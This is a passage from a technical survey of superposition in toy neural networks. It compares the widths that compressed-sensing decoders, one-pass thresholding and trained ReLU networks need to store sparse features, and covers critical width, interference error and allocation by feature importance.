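Interference can raise an inactive feature to kμ and reduce an active one to 1 − (k − 1)μ, so a threshold works if (2k − 1)μ is below 1. The paper proves that this limit is exact for such frames whenever n is greater than m + 1, because the signs of the overlaps are balanced enough for the worst case to occur. For k = 50, μ must be below 1/99, which requires more than 4,950 dimensions when n = 10,000. Equiangular tight frames exist only at certain sizes, so there may be none at exactly 4,951.

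This worst-case width is below the 5,804 dimensions that Vompa's formula requires for a typical input, because the formula is for random directions. At half as many dimensions as features, a tight frame has an average squared overlap about half that of random directions and, unlike them, has no unusually large overlaps for an adversary to exploit. For n = 10,000 and k = 50, the sorting condition would require roughly 82,000 dimensions if the overlaps were Gaussian, so no set of random directions with fewer dimensions than features is likely to satisfy it. The frame's advantage mostly disappears when n is much larger than m. At 307 dimensions, the smallest possible average squared overlap is only 3% below that of random directions.

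*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* also analyzes random inputs, with W fixed and each feature active independently with probability p. If the columns of W have length 1, low overlaps and an even spread over the space, the decoder finds the right set with probability at least 1 − η once m exceeds about 8k ln(2n/η), where k = pn. This is Vompa's formula with ε = 0.5, so it again gives 5,804 dimensions. The derivation doesn't need random directions because independent firing makes the interference random, with a variance of about k/m.

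The exact condition also includes a penalty for the largest overlap. At n = 10,000 and η = 0.01, the condition can't hold if any two directions overlap by more than 0.052. Random directions at this width have a largest overlap of around 0.07, so the theorem covers carefully spread directions but not random ones.

These results assume that features fire independently, or that the set of active features is independent of their directions. Features that often occur together and also have overlapping directions can cause far more interference than the k/m estimate. The worst-case bounds cover such features, but the number of dimensions they require grows as k². It is hard to say which estimate is closer for a real network without knowing which features occur together.

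Guo and colleagues suggest that the critical width of a trained network is the width below which one thresholding step stops working.

### Widths for one example

The table applies these results to n = 10,000 and k = 50.

| Decoder | What it recovers | Width | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive search, exact readings | Every 50-sparse vector | 100 | 100 |
| ℓ1 minimisation, random directions, exact readings | Typical non-negative vectors with 50 active entries | About 307 | 32.6 |
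| One pass, random directions | Any one set of 50 active features, to within 0.5, with a failure rate of at most 1% | 5,804 | 1.7 |
| One pass, equiangular tight frame | Active set of every 50-sparse input of zeros and ones | More than 4,950 | 2.0 |
| One pass, any directions | Active set of every 50-sparse input of zeros and ones | At least 1,937 | At most 5.2 |
| One pass, random directions, bound by Garg and colleagues | Every 50-sparse vector with values from −1 to 1, to within 0.5 | About 460,000, more than n | None |

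The first width is 2k, and the second is the typical-case ℓ1 threshold at p = 0.005. Requiring ℓ1 minimisation to recover every 50-sparse vector would increase the second width by only a constant factor, since the order stays k log(n/k). For one-pass decoders, requiring recovery of every k-sparse vector raises the order from k to nearly k².

In the typical case, the gap between one-pass decoding and ℓ1 minimisation depends on n. With 50 active features among 10,000, one-pass decoding needs about 19 times as many dimensions. With 50 among 10 million, it needs about ten times as many (about 8,600 against roughly 850) and stores more than 1,000 features per dimension. A one-pass decoder can therefore handle very large numbers of features if very few are active, but it does badly when many are. At n = 10,000 and a 1% failure rate, the formula gives more than one feature per dimension only for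 k up to 86.

### Decoders that take several steps

A decoder can do better than one pass without solving the whole ℓ1 problem. In the example with 1,000 dimensions, a fixed threshold lets through about 126 inactive features. But the strongest readout is typically about 1.5 among the 50 active features and about 0.9 among the 9,950 inactive ones, so choosing only the strongest readout is safe. Subtracting that feature's contribution removes its interference from every other readout, which makes the next choice a little easier. The decoder can repeat these steps, and each pass has to identify only one feature correctly.

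Iterative hard thresholding estimates all features together. It computes the part of h that its current estimate doesn't explain, uses that remainder to correct every feature's value, keeps only the k largest values, and repeats.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) compares one-pass and iterative decoders on synthetic data with known features. With 10,000 features, linear probes had a correlation score below 0.1, even though they were trained on the true feature values. FISTA, an iterative algorithm for ℓ1 problems, was given the true matrix W and scored at least 0.83 at every size tested, with an accuracy of at least 0.97. The test inputs came from outside the training distribution, which is hard for probes because they can learn to rely on the feature combinations seen in training.

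That advantage depends on knowing W. In the same experiments, sparse autoencoders learned feature directions that were substantially wrong, and replacing their encoders with FISTA while keeping those directions didn't help.

Vompa instead trained the directions and the iterative encoder together on the activations of real models, allowing 32 active dictionary entries per input. For the image model CLIP, a standard one-pass encoder explained 70.0% of the variance, 16 steps of iterative hard thresholding explained 75.8%, and 32 steps of matching pursuit explained 76.2%. For the language model Qwen3-4B, all the encoders explained about 99.9% of the variance. Replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions raised its loss by 0.100 with the one-pass encoder, 0.132 with 16 steps of hard thresholding, and 0.041 with matching pursuit.

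Vompa attributes the difference to the activation values. In the language model, a few features are much stronger than the rest, and matching pursuit can remove them before they distort the estimates of weaker ones. These results show that the choice of decoder matters in real networks, but they don't show that the networks themselves decode features iteratively. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can, in principle, do this kind of decoding across their layers.

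### Bits per dimension

Decoders also differ in how much information they extract from each dimension. Identifying which 50 of 10,000 features are active takes about 450 bits, not counting the features' values. ℓ1 minimisation extracts about 1.5 bits per dimension at 307 dimensions, while the one-pass decoder extracts 0.08 at 5,804 dimensions.

Research on hyperdimensional computing, which represents structured data by combining long random vectors, gives similar numbers for strong decoders. *Efficient Decoding of Compositional Structure in Holistic Representations* (2023) combines decoders from compressed sensing with interference cancellation, which subtracts the parts already decoded. This raised the best reported rate from 1.20 to 1.40 bits per dimension for small codebooks (the lists of candidate vectors) and from 0.60 to 1.26 for larger ones. At the new rates, the 450 bits would fit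 into about 320 to 360 dimensions, close to the width for ℓ1 minimisation. The comparison is approximate because an information rate is an average and can be high even when some decoded symbols are wrong, while the 5,804 dimensions are for a decoder that gets all 10,000 features right in 99% of cases.

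## Accepting interference instead of recovering exactly

A toy network doesn't need the thousands of dimensions that a one-pass decoder requires to identify every active feature. Storing a feature with a noisy readout lowers the network's training loss whenever the noise adds less loss than leaving the feature out would.

### Benefit and interference

Elhage and colleagues describe the loss as a balance between two terms. For the network without the ReLU, it is roughly

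L ≈ Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first sum, which Elhage and colleagues call the feature benefit, falls as the network gives more features a direction of length 1. The second sum is the interference, which rises whenever two directions overlap.

With the ReLU, the loss depends on how many features are active at once, so they group the inputs by that number. With five features and p = 0.1, for example, 59% of inputs have no active feature, 33% have one and only 8% have two or more. The rarer the features, the less the inputs with several active features matter. Adding up the loss over inputs in which a single feature is active with value 1 gives

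L₁ = Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖Wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

The ReLU removes negative interference from the second sum, and a negative bias bⱼ also removes small positive interference. But the bias also lowers the output of feature j when that feature is active.

We can calculate the resulting error for the pentagon, where neighbouring directions have a cosine of 0.309. Suppose that every direction has a squared length of 1.447 and every bias is −0.447. An active feature with value 1 then adds 0.309 × 1.447 = 0.447 to each neighbour's output, which the bias cancels, and its own output is exactly 1. Weaker activations shrink. A value of 0.5 comes back as 0.28, and any value below 0.31 comes back as zero. For values spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the average squared error is 0.032, compared with 0.333 for a feature whose output is always zero. A smaller bias would distort weak activations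 less but let some interference through, so the best bias is a compromise.

Guo and colleagues calculate when storing one more feature lowers a network's loss. They start from a network that stores m features at right angles and drops the rest. With active values between 0 and 2, as in their experiments, dropping a feature adds 4p/3 − p² to the expected squared error, while storing it opposite one of the m stored features adds only 4p²/3. At p = 0.005, these errors are 0.0066 and 0.000033, so the error from interference is about 200 times smaller. A network with rare, independent features can therefore always lower its loss by storing more than m of them.

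### The critical width

This comparison doesn't settle how many more than m features to represent. Each extra feature adds interference to the others, and with 50 features active at once, inputs with a single active feature no longer dominate the loss. To study this case, Guo and colleagues trained networks of different widths for 30,000 steps, with n = 10,000 interchangeable features and p = 0.005. When they repeated several settings with ten random seeds, the results varied too little to show up in their plots.

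In narrow networks, the features split into two groups even though nothing in the data distinguishes them. One group has directions of length around 1, and the other has lengths near zero. The biases split in the same way. As the width increases, more features move into the first group, until every feature has a direction of nearly the same length. Guo and colleagues define the critical width as the smallest width at which this happens.

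Their theory treats the network as r stored features, which share one length and one bias, and n − r dropped features with no direction at all. For a dropped feature, the best the network can do is to output the feature's average value. The loss is then

L_drop = (v̄² + σ_v²) p − v̄² p²

where v̄ is the mean of the active values and σ_v² is their variance. For values between 0 and 2, v̄ = 1 and σ_v² = 1/3, so L_drop is 0.0066. In the trained networks, the biases of dropped features usually end up negative, which makes the output zero. This adds only v̄²p², or 0.000025, and the ReLU then blocks the gradient that would correct it.

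For a stored feature, they treat the interference as Gaussian noise with variance

σ² = pr (v̄² + σ_v²) × (r − m) / (m(r − 1))

The first factor is the average number of active stored features, the second is the average square of an active value, and the third is the smallest possible average squared overlap between r directions in m dimensions. When m is much smaller than r, the third factor is close to 1/m, which is the average squared overlap between random directions.

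The noise and the bias cause three kinds of error. Noise that exceeds the bias produces false outputs for inactive features. Noise also distorts the outputs of active features, and the bias shrinks them. Longer directions can make up for the shrinking on average, but they can't correct strong and weak activations at the same time, so an error proportional to σ_v² remains. This error would disappear if all active values were equal.

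For very rare features, false outputs would dominate unless the bias were large compared with the noise, because there are about 1/p inactive features for every active one. The best bias is then about √(2 ln(1/p)) standard deviations of the noise. This makes the shrinking the largest error, and the loss per stored feature becomes

L_store ≈ 2σ_v² p² (r/m) ln(1/p)

The logarithm comes from the square of the bias. At p = 0.005, the features are not rare enough for this limit to be accurate. The formula gives a bias of 3.3 standard deviations, but minimising the three errors numerically gives about 2.5.

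The total loss over all features is

r L_store + (n − r) L_drop ≈ 2σ_v² p² ln(1/p) r²/m + (n − r) p (v̄² + σ_v²)

The first term grows as r² because each new feature both receives interference and adds to everyone else's. The minimum is at

r = m (v̄² + σ_v²) / (4σ_v² p ln(1/p))

and r reaches n, so that the network stores every feature, at

m* = [4σ_v² / (v̄² + σ_v²)] k ln(n/k), with k = pn.

This critical width is twice the width at which storing a feature and dropping it give the same average loss, because adding the last feature also increases the loss of all the features already stored.

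For values between 0 and 2, the factor in brackets is exactly 1, and the formula gives 50 × ln(200), or about 265 dimensions. The factor is also 1 for the original toy inputs, which have values between 0 and 1, because scaling all values only rescales the loss.

Guo and colleagues don't locate the critical width precisely, but they count their networks with at least 350 dimensions as storing every feature in this experiment, so the limiting formula's estimate is a little low. Minimising their approximate loss numerically for inputs with exactly 50 active features gives a critical width of about 340, which fits the experiment much better.

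By the participation ratio, the network stores 10,000/350, or 28.6, features per dimension at 350 dimensions. This should be close to the maximum, since Guo and colleagues find that the ratio peaks around the critical width and falls in wider networks, which have no more features to store. The limiting formula would give 37.7. ℓ1 minimisation needs about 307 dimensions for inputs with exactly 50 active features and about 371 for nearly all random inputs, so by this count the trained network packs its features about as densely as ℓ1 minimisation does.

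The agreement in the constant is partly luck. The formula gives a critical width of zero when all active values are equal and a larger width as their spread increases, but in experiments with 16 active features on average, the critical width decreased with spread. Solving the approximation numerically reproduces this decrease, so the error is in the limiting formula. The growth with k ln(n/k) has better support. When Guo and colleagues varied the average number of active features and divided each width by k ln(n/k), the transitions coincided.

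The critical width also depends on how much k, the number of active features, varies from input to input. Guo and colleagues generated inputs in which k varied more than it would if features fired independently. The critical width increased because interference is strongest on inputs with many active features. In the extreme case where all features always fire together with the same value, a single dimension would be enough, but they didn't test inputs close to that case.

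### The error that remains

Above its threshold, ℓ1 minimisation returns the input exactly, and extra dimensions can't improve on that. Crossing the critical width doesn't have this effect. In the limit of rare features, the loss there is still half of what it would be if the network dropped every feature. It then falls gradually, and for widths well above m* but well below n it is about

L ≈ (2σ_v² k² / (nm)) ln(n/k)

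so doubling the width halves the loss. Below the critical width, the dropped features dominate the loss, which grows in proportion to k and depends only weakly on m. Above it, the loss grows roughly as k², because a larger k means more active features and more interference on each of them.

The next table shows how much error remains for n = 10,000 and k = 50, using the Gaussian approximation without the limiting formula. An unexplained share of 100% means the network does no better than dropping every feature.

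| m | Features per dimension | Share of the variance left unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 28.6 | 51% |
| 500 | 20 | 36% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 5 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 2 | 1.5% |

By the participation ratio, the network stores all 10,000 features at 350 dimensions, but its readouts are poor. By the same approximation, only about 23 of the 50 active features produce a positive output, and so do about 55 of the 9,950 inactive ones. Most active features with values below 1 produce no positive output. At 371 dimensions, where ℓ1 minimisation recovers nearly every input exactly, the toy network leaves about half of the variance unexplained.

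If a feature counts as stored only when its R² is at least 0.95, the network stores none until it has about 2,500 dimensions, or 4 features per dimension. With a threshold of 0.9, it needs about 1,500 dimensions, or 7 features per dimension. A participation ratio of 28.6 features per dimension and a count of 4 accurately stored features per dimension can therefore both be correct for the same inputs, at different widths.

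The trained networks do slightly better than the table. Guo and colleagues trained a variant in which all directions must have the same length. This variant closely matches the original network above the critical width. Its average squared overlap reached the theoretical minimum, which meant training could lower the loss further only by changing the shape of the noise. The resulting noise had a lighter positive tail than a Gaussian, so fewer false outputs got past the bias. This advantage disappears as m/n goes to zero.

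They also froze the directions at their random starting values and trained only one shared length and one shared bias. The loss curve had a similar shape as before and bent in a similar place. So in a large network with interchangeable features, training the directions matters much less than choosing the length and bias. In the small networks of Elhage and colleagues, by contrast, the exact geometry determines the result.

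The 1/m law may also apply to language models. According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues (2025) derived the law from overlaps between nearly random directions and compared it with open-weight models. The loss fell with width with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, compared with the predicted 1. Liu and colleagues treated tokens as features and examined the models' final output matrix. Shi and colleagues point out that a matching exponent doesn't identify the cause of the scaling in the rest of the network.

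### Why a better activation function doesn't remove the error

*The Persian Rug* (Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger, 2024) shows that most of the remaining error is not due to the ReLU. It studies the toy network with separate encoding and decoding matrices and interchangeable features with values between 0 and 1, in the limit of large n with m/n fixed.

As n grows, their trained networks become uniform in every respect that affects the loss. Each output responds to its own feature with the same strength a, has the same negative bias b, and receives interference with the same variance σ². In one network with 512 features and p = 0.045, the response was 1.29 ± 0.01 and the bias −0.18 ± 0.01. The individual overlaps looked like random noise. For large n, the loss therefore depends on only three numbers, a, b and σ². Training can choose a and b freely, but the interference has a minimum variance, measured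 relative to the feature's own signal:

σ² ≥ (p/3 − p²/4)(n/m − 1)

To test whether anything else matters, they built weights by hand that reach this minimum. They started from a Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are perpendicular to each other, and used m of its n rows to form the directions. A plot of the resulting overlaps looks like a Persian rug. After they tuned a and b, the hand-built network had essentially the same loss as the trained one, although the trained weights have none of the rug's regular structure.

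In very narrow networks, the loss per feature is about p/3, which is the loss from dropping the feature. Once m/n is much larger than p, the loss falls to at most a constant times

p² (n/m) ln(1/p)

which agrees with the formula of Guo and colleagues. The two analyses differ in narrow networks. Cowsik and colleagues saw unequal responses in some networks with only 128 features and suggested that they came from the small size. Guo and colleagues found that below the critical width, the split into stored and dropped features persists at n = 10,000 and lowers the loss.

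Cowsik and colleagues then ask how much a different activation function could help. Even if a decoder were given the exact set of active features, its input for each one would still be the value plus interference, which it couldn't separate. Its average squared error per active feature would be at least a constant times σ², so the loss per feature would be at least of order p² n/m. This bound applies to any decoder that processes each readout separately, and to decoders that keep only some of the readouts, such as the k largest.

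They conclude that such changes can improve the ReLU by at most a constant factor. But their two bounds differ by a factor of ln(1/p), which leaves room for a slightly larger improvement. That factor comes from the shrinking, and a decoder could largely avoid it by setting readouts below a threshold to zero and leaving larger ones unchanged.

When the interference is weak, the error on each active feature is close to σ², and the unexplained share of the variance is then about p(n/m − 1). To keep this below a small tolerance ε, a large network with elementwise decoding can store at most about

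n/m ≈ 1 + ε/p

features per dimension. At p = 0.005 and ε = 0.05, this is about 11, compared with 4 for the ReLU network. The limit assumes many small sources of interference. In an antipodal pair, the interference comes from a single feature, and the unexplained share is only p/2 instead of the p that the formula predicts.

### What a power activation can store

*Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* gives rigorous bounds for a network that raises each readout to an odd power q and has no bias. The power suppresses small values, as a negative bias does. Cubing leaves a readout of 1 unchanged and turns an interference of 0.1 into 0.001, but it also distorts active values other than 1.

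The paper measures how far the network lowers the total loss compared with always returning zero. Without superposition, the reduction is of order pm, or about p for each of m features. With superposition, for large enough m and n > mᵠ, the best reduction is

at least of order min(p mᵠ, m p^(1/q)) and at most of order p mᵠ.

When p is below m⁻ᵠ, the two bounds match, and the network performs as if it stored about mᵠ features. With cubing and m = 10, that would be on the order of 1,000 features in ten dimensions if p is below about 0.001.

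The upper bound comes from expanding the power. With q = 3, each output is a weighted sum of the m³ products of three hidden values, so the network can't do better than the best linear decoder of those products. Each product can lower the loss by at most order p. For the lower bound, the paper uses arithmetic in finite fields to construct mᵠ directions whose overlaps are all at most a constant times 1/√m. After the power is applied, the interference from one active feature on all the other outputs adds up to only a constant.

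For denser features, the paper proves a second upper bound on the reduction in loss, of order m. The proof doesn't depend on the activation function, so the bound covers every decoder, including ones that solve an optimisation problem. It requires the active values to have a smooth distribution similar to a Gaussian, and the toy network's uniform values don't meet this condition. Storing a feature accurately lowers the loss by order p, so the bound allows at most order 1/p accurately stored features per dimension. Wu and Verdú's limit for recovering random inputs without error is also 1/p. For inputs of this kind, tolerating a small average error therefore raises an ideal decoder's capacity by at most a constant factor.

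The exact order is unknown between the two regimes. For cubing at p = 0.005, the lower bound is 34 features per dimension and the upper bound is 200, both up to unknown constant factors. Simulations with 10 and 15 dimensions and 6,000 features agreed with the theory for very rare features but were ambiguous for denser ones. The paper also expresses doubt that gradient descent finds directions as carefully arranged as those in its construction.

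### Recovery bounds that permit errors

Compressed sensing also has results that tolerate errors, mostly for noisy measurements. Reeves and Gastpar (2010), in *Approximate Sparsity Pattern Recovery*, ask how many measurements a decoder needs to identify most of the active features. They define the error D as the share of active features the decoder misses or the share of the features it names that are inactive, whichever is larger.

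If the number of measurements per feature and the signal-to-noise ratio are both fixed, no decoder can make D go to zero as n grows. Exact recovery needs on the order of k log n measurements when the active values have a fixed minimum size, and at a fixed density this grows faster than n. If a constant share of errors is allowed, on the order of k log(n/k) measurements are enough, which at a fixed density grows only in proportion to n. This explains why the critical width of a trained network can contain ln(n/k), while the width needed by a one-pass decoder that must get every feature right contains ln n.

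Their simplest lower bound is

m ≥ 2n R(D) / ln(1 + SNR)

where SNR is the variance of the signal in one reading divided by the variance of the noise. R(D) is the information per feature needed to describe the active set with error at most D:

R(D) = H(p) − p H(D) − (1 − p) H(pD/(1 − p))

Here, H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q) is the entropy of an event with probability q. The first term is the information in the exact active set, and the other two subtract the information the decoder is allowed to get wrong.

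The next table applies this bound to n = 10,000 and k = 50. The last column gives an estimate for a one-pass decoder with exact readings, random directions and active features that all have the value 1. The estimate assumes Gaussian interference with variance k/m and a threshold at which both kinds of error equal D.

| Error allowed (D) | Bits needed to describe the active set | Any decoder, SNR = 1 | Any decoder, SNR = 1,000 | One pass, exact readings |
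|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 406 | At least 813 | At least 82 | About 1,310 |
| 10% | 369 | At least 737 | At least 74 | About 1,050 |
| 50% | 152 | At least 304 | At least 31 | About 390 |

An exact description takes about 450 bits, and allowing 5% errors reduces this by only a tenth, because most of the bits are needed to locate each active feature among 200 candidates. Allowing errors helps the one-pass decoder much more. By the same Gaussian estimate, with the best threshold (about 0.57), it needs about 3,700 dimensions to get all 10,000 features right on 99% of inputs, but only about 1,310 if it may get 5% of the active set wrong.

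Reeves and Gastpar point out that their simple bound is too weak when D is small, since it stays finite at D = 0. Their stronger bound shows that the number of measurements needed depends on the weakest active features. If active values have a minimum size, the number of measurements must grow at least as ln(1/D) as D shrinks. If active values can be arbitrarily close to zero, as in the toy network, the number must grow much faster. For uniform values, the bound implies growth of order ln(1/D)/D², so halving the error rate takes more than four times as many measurements.

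The companion paper, *The Sampling Rate-Distortion Tradeoff for Sparsity Pattern Recovery in Compressed Sensing* (Reeves and Gastpar, 2010), shows that practical decoders can reach a small constant error rate. It compares an exhaustive search with several faster methods, including the matched filter and an iterative algorithm called approximate message passing. The matched filter takes the dot product of the readings with each feature's direction and keeps the k largest results. The toy network does nearly the same thing, but uses a fixed bias instead of choosing the top k. The fast methods are close to optimal in some settings and far from it in others. When the noise is weak, the number of measurements needed depends mainly on how much computation the decoder can do, and when D must be small, it depends mainly on the size of the smallest active values.

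Both findings help determine which bound is fair for the toy network. Its readings contain no noise, so the lower bound for an arbitrary decoder falls towards zero and constrains almost nothing. The limit has to come from restricting the decoder to one pass, where interference acts as noise that more precise readings don't reduce.

Counting wrongly identified features also matches the training loss poorly. The weakest tenth of a set of uniform values holds only 0.1% of the total squared signal, so a network can miss all of those features with almost no increase in loss. Adding the many dimensions that a low D requires would therefore barely lower the loss. The estimate of 1 + ε/p features per dimension fits the toy network better because it limits the average squared error of a one-pass decoder. At p = 0.005 with 5% of the variance left unexplained, it allows about 11 features per dimension,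 and the ReLU network reaches 4. The ℓ1 threshold of 32.6 is higher than both, even though it allows no error.

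## Unequal importance

A recovery guarantee gives every entry of x equal weight, and exact recovery fails if the decoder gets even one feature wrong. The toy network's loss multiplies the squared error on feature i by that feature's importance Iᵢ, so a network can drop many unimportant features and still have a low loss. In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues gave 20 features importances proportional to 0.7ⁱ and trained networks with five hidden dimensions. The first five features hold 83% of the total importance. A network that stores only these, and outputs the mean value of each of the other 15, leaves 17% of the importance-weighted variance unexplained.

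### Two features of different importance

The example with two features in one dimension shows when a less important feature is worth storing. Let each feature be 0 or 1 with firing probability p, and let I₁ be at least as large as I₂. If the network gives the whole dimension to feature 1 and returns zero for feature 2, the expected loss is I₂p. If the two features form an antipodal pair, both outputs are wrong by 1 whenever both features fire, so the expected loss is (I₁ + I₂)p². Sharing therefore has the lower loss when

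p < I₂ / (I₁ + I₂).

The threshold is 1/2 for equal importances, as before, and falls to 1/11 (about 0.09) if feature 1 is ten times as important as feature 2. At p = 0.2 with importances 10 and 1, the loss is 0.2 from dropping feature 2 and 0.44 from sharing. Most of the sharing loss (0.40) comes from errors on feature 1, which the network could have stored perfectly by dropping feature 2.

If the network outputs the average of the dropped feature, dropping it adds only I₂p(1 − p) to the loss. Sharing then gives a lower loss when p is below I₂ / (I₁ + 2I₂), which is 1/3 when the importances are equal and 1/12 when I₁ is ten times I₂.

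With the toy network's uniform inputs, each output of an antipodal pair has an expected squared error of p²/6, so storing both features in one dimension gives a loss of (I₁ + I₂)p²/6. Dropping feature 2 gives a loss of I₂(p/3 − p²/4). Sharing the dimension gives the lower loss when p < 4/(2R + 5), where R = I₁/I₂.

| Importance ratio | 0-or-1 features, dropped feature returned as zero | 0-or-1 features, dropped feature returned as its average | Uniform values, dropped feature returned as its average |
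|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.083 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 0.0098 | 0.020 |

When one feature is much more important than the other, the threshold is inversely proportional to the ratio of their importances. A feature with a hundredth of its partner's importance can share a dimension with it only if both features are very rare.

### The phase diagram

Elhage and colleagues mapped these outcomes by training networks with two features and one hidden dimension. They fixed the first feature's importance at 1 and varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and the firing probability from 1 to 0.01. For each combination, they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. The map has three regions, where the network drops the second feature, stores it in superposition, or gives it the whole dimension.

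*Toy Models of Superposition* compares the map with a calculation that considers only three sets of weights, [1, 0], [0, 1] and [1, −1], and picks the one with the lowest loss. For uniformly distributed feature values, the calculation gives a wedge-shaped region where the two features share the dimension. This region extends up to p = 4/7 when the features are equally important, but only to p = 0.16 at either end of the importance range. Above it, the more important feature takes the whole dimension. At p = 0.8, for example, the second feature goes from having none of the dimension to having all of it as its importance rises past 1.

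The best loss is continuous across these boundaries, but its slope changes abruptly because a different set of weights becomes the best. Elhage and colleagues call this a first-order phase change, by analogy with physics. The trained map also showed sharp boundaries, except for a blurry area where the three regions meet. In Tom McGrath's exact solution of the network without a bias, the best weights in that area change smoothly with sparsity instead of jumping, which explains the blur.

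Gerraty (2023), in *Exact Phase Transitions in TMS*, found one boundary exactly for equal importances, also without a bias. The antipodal solution becomes the best when the sparsity exceeds (3 + 4√14)/43 ≈ 0.418, or p falls below 0.582. This threshold for p is slightly above 4/7 because the best antipodal directions are a little longer than 1. Gerraty also showed that the antipodal solution and the solution with both weights equal to 1/√2 are local minima at every sparsity, so gradient descent can end in either, even when the other has a lower loss.

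With three features in two dimensions, Elhage and colleagues found another kind of jump. Suppose two features have importance 1 and the third has importance r. When the features are rare, the best of their candidate solutions pairs two features and gives the other its own dimension. An antipodal pair adds p²/6 times its members' total importance to the loss, so the network should pair the two least important features. The third feature is therefore in the pair when r is below 1 and has its own dimension when r is above 1, however rare the features are.

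In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson repeated both experiments with importances from 0.1 to 3. They kept the best of ten networks at each point and again found sharp changes. They also trained mixtures of experts, which send each input to only some of several smaller networks. In these models the changes were mostly gradual, so the sharp boundaries depend partly on the architecture.

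### Twenty features in five dimensions

In the experiment with 20 features, Elhage and colleagues varied p from 1 to 0.001. When p = 1, the network uses its five dimensions for the five most important features, as a linear network would, and sets the biases of the other 15 to their averages. As p falls, the network stores more features. The least important stored features and the most important dropped ones are the first to share dimensions, in antipodal pairs. The top features keep their own dimensions for longer. When the features are very rare, all of them share dimensions.

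The loss from antipodal pairs explains this order. It depends only on which features are in pairs, not on which feature is paired with which, so the network should pair the least important features it stores. If it already has q pairs, adding another lets it store the most important dropped feature, at rank m + q + 1, but takes the dedicated dimension away from the feature at rank m − q. The extra pair lowers the loss if p < 4/(2R + 5), where R is the importance of the feature at rank m − q divided by that of the feature at rank m + q + 1. For importances 0.7ⁱ, R is 1.4 for the first pair, 2.9 for the second, 5.9 for the third and 12.1 for the fourth, so the thresholds are p = 0.51, 0.37, 0.24 and 0.14.

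The table gives the allocations that follow from this rule for two of the networks that Elhage and colleagues trained.

| Network | p | Own dimension | In antipodal pairs | Dropped | Features per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n = 20, m = 5, importance 0.7ⁱ | 1 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 1.0 |
| | 0.3 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 1.4 |
| | 0.1 | 1 | 8 | 11 | 1.8 |
| n = 80, m = 20, importance 0.9ⁱ | 1 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 1.0 |
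| | 0.3 | 13 | 14 | 53 | 1.35 |
| | 0.1 | 6 | 28 | 46 | 1.7 |

Elhage and colleagues found that the larger network behaves almost like a scaled-up copy of the smaller one. It has four times as many dimensions, and its importances fall by about the same factor over four features (0.9⁴ = 0.66) as the smaller network's do over one.

The rule covers only dedicated dimensions and antipodal pairs, so it stops being useful once every dimension holds a pair. In the smaller network this happens at about p = 0.07. Chaudhari and colleagues trained a network with 20 features, six dimensions, importances 0.7ⁱ and p = 0.1. For that network, the rule gives two features with their own dimensions and eight in pairs, a total of ten, which matches the number the trained network represented.

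### How Scherlis and colleagues allocate capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat the same trade-off as the division of a fixed budget. The budget is m dimensions, and a feature's capacity is its dimensionality Dᵢ. Assume that more capacity never raises the loss and that some weight matrix achieves every permitted division. The network should then use the whole budget, and the best division depends on how much the loss falls when feature i gets slightly more capacity, −∂L/∂Dᵢ. At the minimum, there is a threshold such that:

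- features with a capacity between 0 and 1 all have a marginal loss reduction equal to the threshold;
- features with a full dimension have a marginal reduction at or above it;
- features with no capacity have a marginal reduction at or below it.

At the optimum, features that share dimensions have equal marginal reductions in loss, because otherwise moving capacity to the feature with the larger reduction would lower the loss further. A feature's capacity can't be less than zero or more than one dimension, so features at those limits don't have to satisfy the equality.

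Whether any features share dimensions depends on how the marginal reduction in loss changes as a feature gains capacity. If it falls, the first fraction of a dimension helps the most, so spreading capacity over several features can be worthwhile. If it rises, each additional fraction helps more than the last, so the best division gives each feature either a full dimension or nothing.

Scherlis and colleagues work this out for a network that differs from the toy autoencoder. It has to compute a single number, y = Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ², by squaring m weighted sums of the inputs and adding up the results with a bias. The coefficient vᵢ acts as the importance of feature i. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and κ is the average of xᵢ⁴. With the best bias, the expected loss is

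(κ − 1) Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum is the error in each feature's coefficient and the second is interference. A large κ makes interference relatively cheap. Written in terms of capacities, the loss has a marginal reduction of 2(‖Wᵢ‖²/Dᵢ)², and when every direction has its best length,

‖Wᵢ‖²/Dᵢ = (κ − 1)vᵢ / ((κ − 3)Dᵢ + 2)

If κ is above 3, the denominator grows with Dᵢ, so returns diminish and features can share dimensions. If κ is below 3, returns increase, and the network gives one full dimension to each of the m features with the largest coefficients. If κ is 3, as it is for a Gaussian variable, the ratio is vᵢ at any capacity.

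For κ above 3, the ratio for feature i falls from (κ − 1)vᵢ/2 when the feature has no capacity to vᵢ when it has a full dimension. All sharing features have the same ratio, λ, and the total budget determines its value. The network therefore drops feature i if vᵢ is below 2λ/(κ − 1), gives it a full dimension if vᵢ is above λ, and makes it share if vᵢ is in between. Among sharing features, the largest coefficient is at most (κ − 1)/2 times the smallest.

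Sparsity widens this range because it raises κ. For values uniform on a range symmetric around zero, κ = 1.8/p, so features can share only when p is below 0.6. At p = 0.1, κ is 18 and the range spans a factor of 8.5.

Suppose, for example, that a network has six features in three dimensions, with five coefficients equal to 1 and the sixth equal to V. At p = 0.1, the network drops the sixth feature when V is below 0.18 and gives it a full dimension when V is above 2.1. At p = 0.01, these thresholds are about 0.02 and 2.5. As the features become rarer, the lower threshold falls towards zero, but the upper one never exceeds 2.5.

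### Where the rule differs from the toy autoencoder

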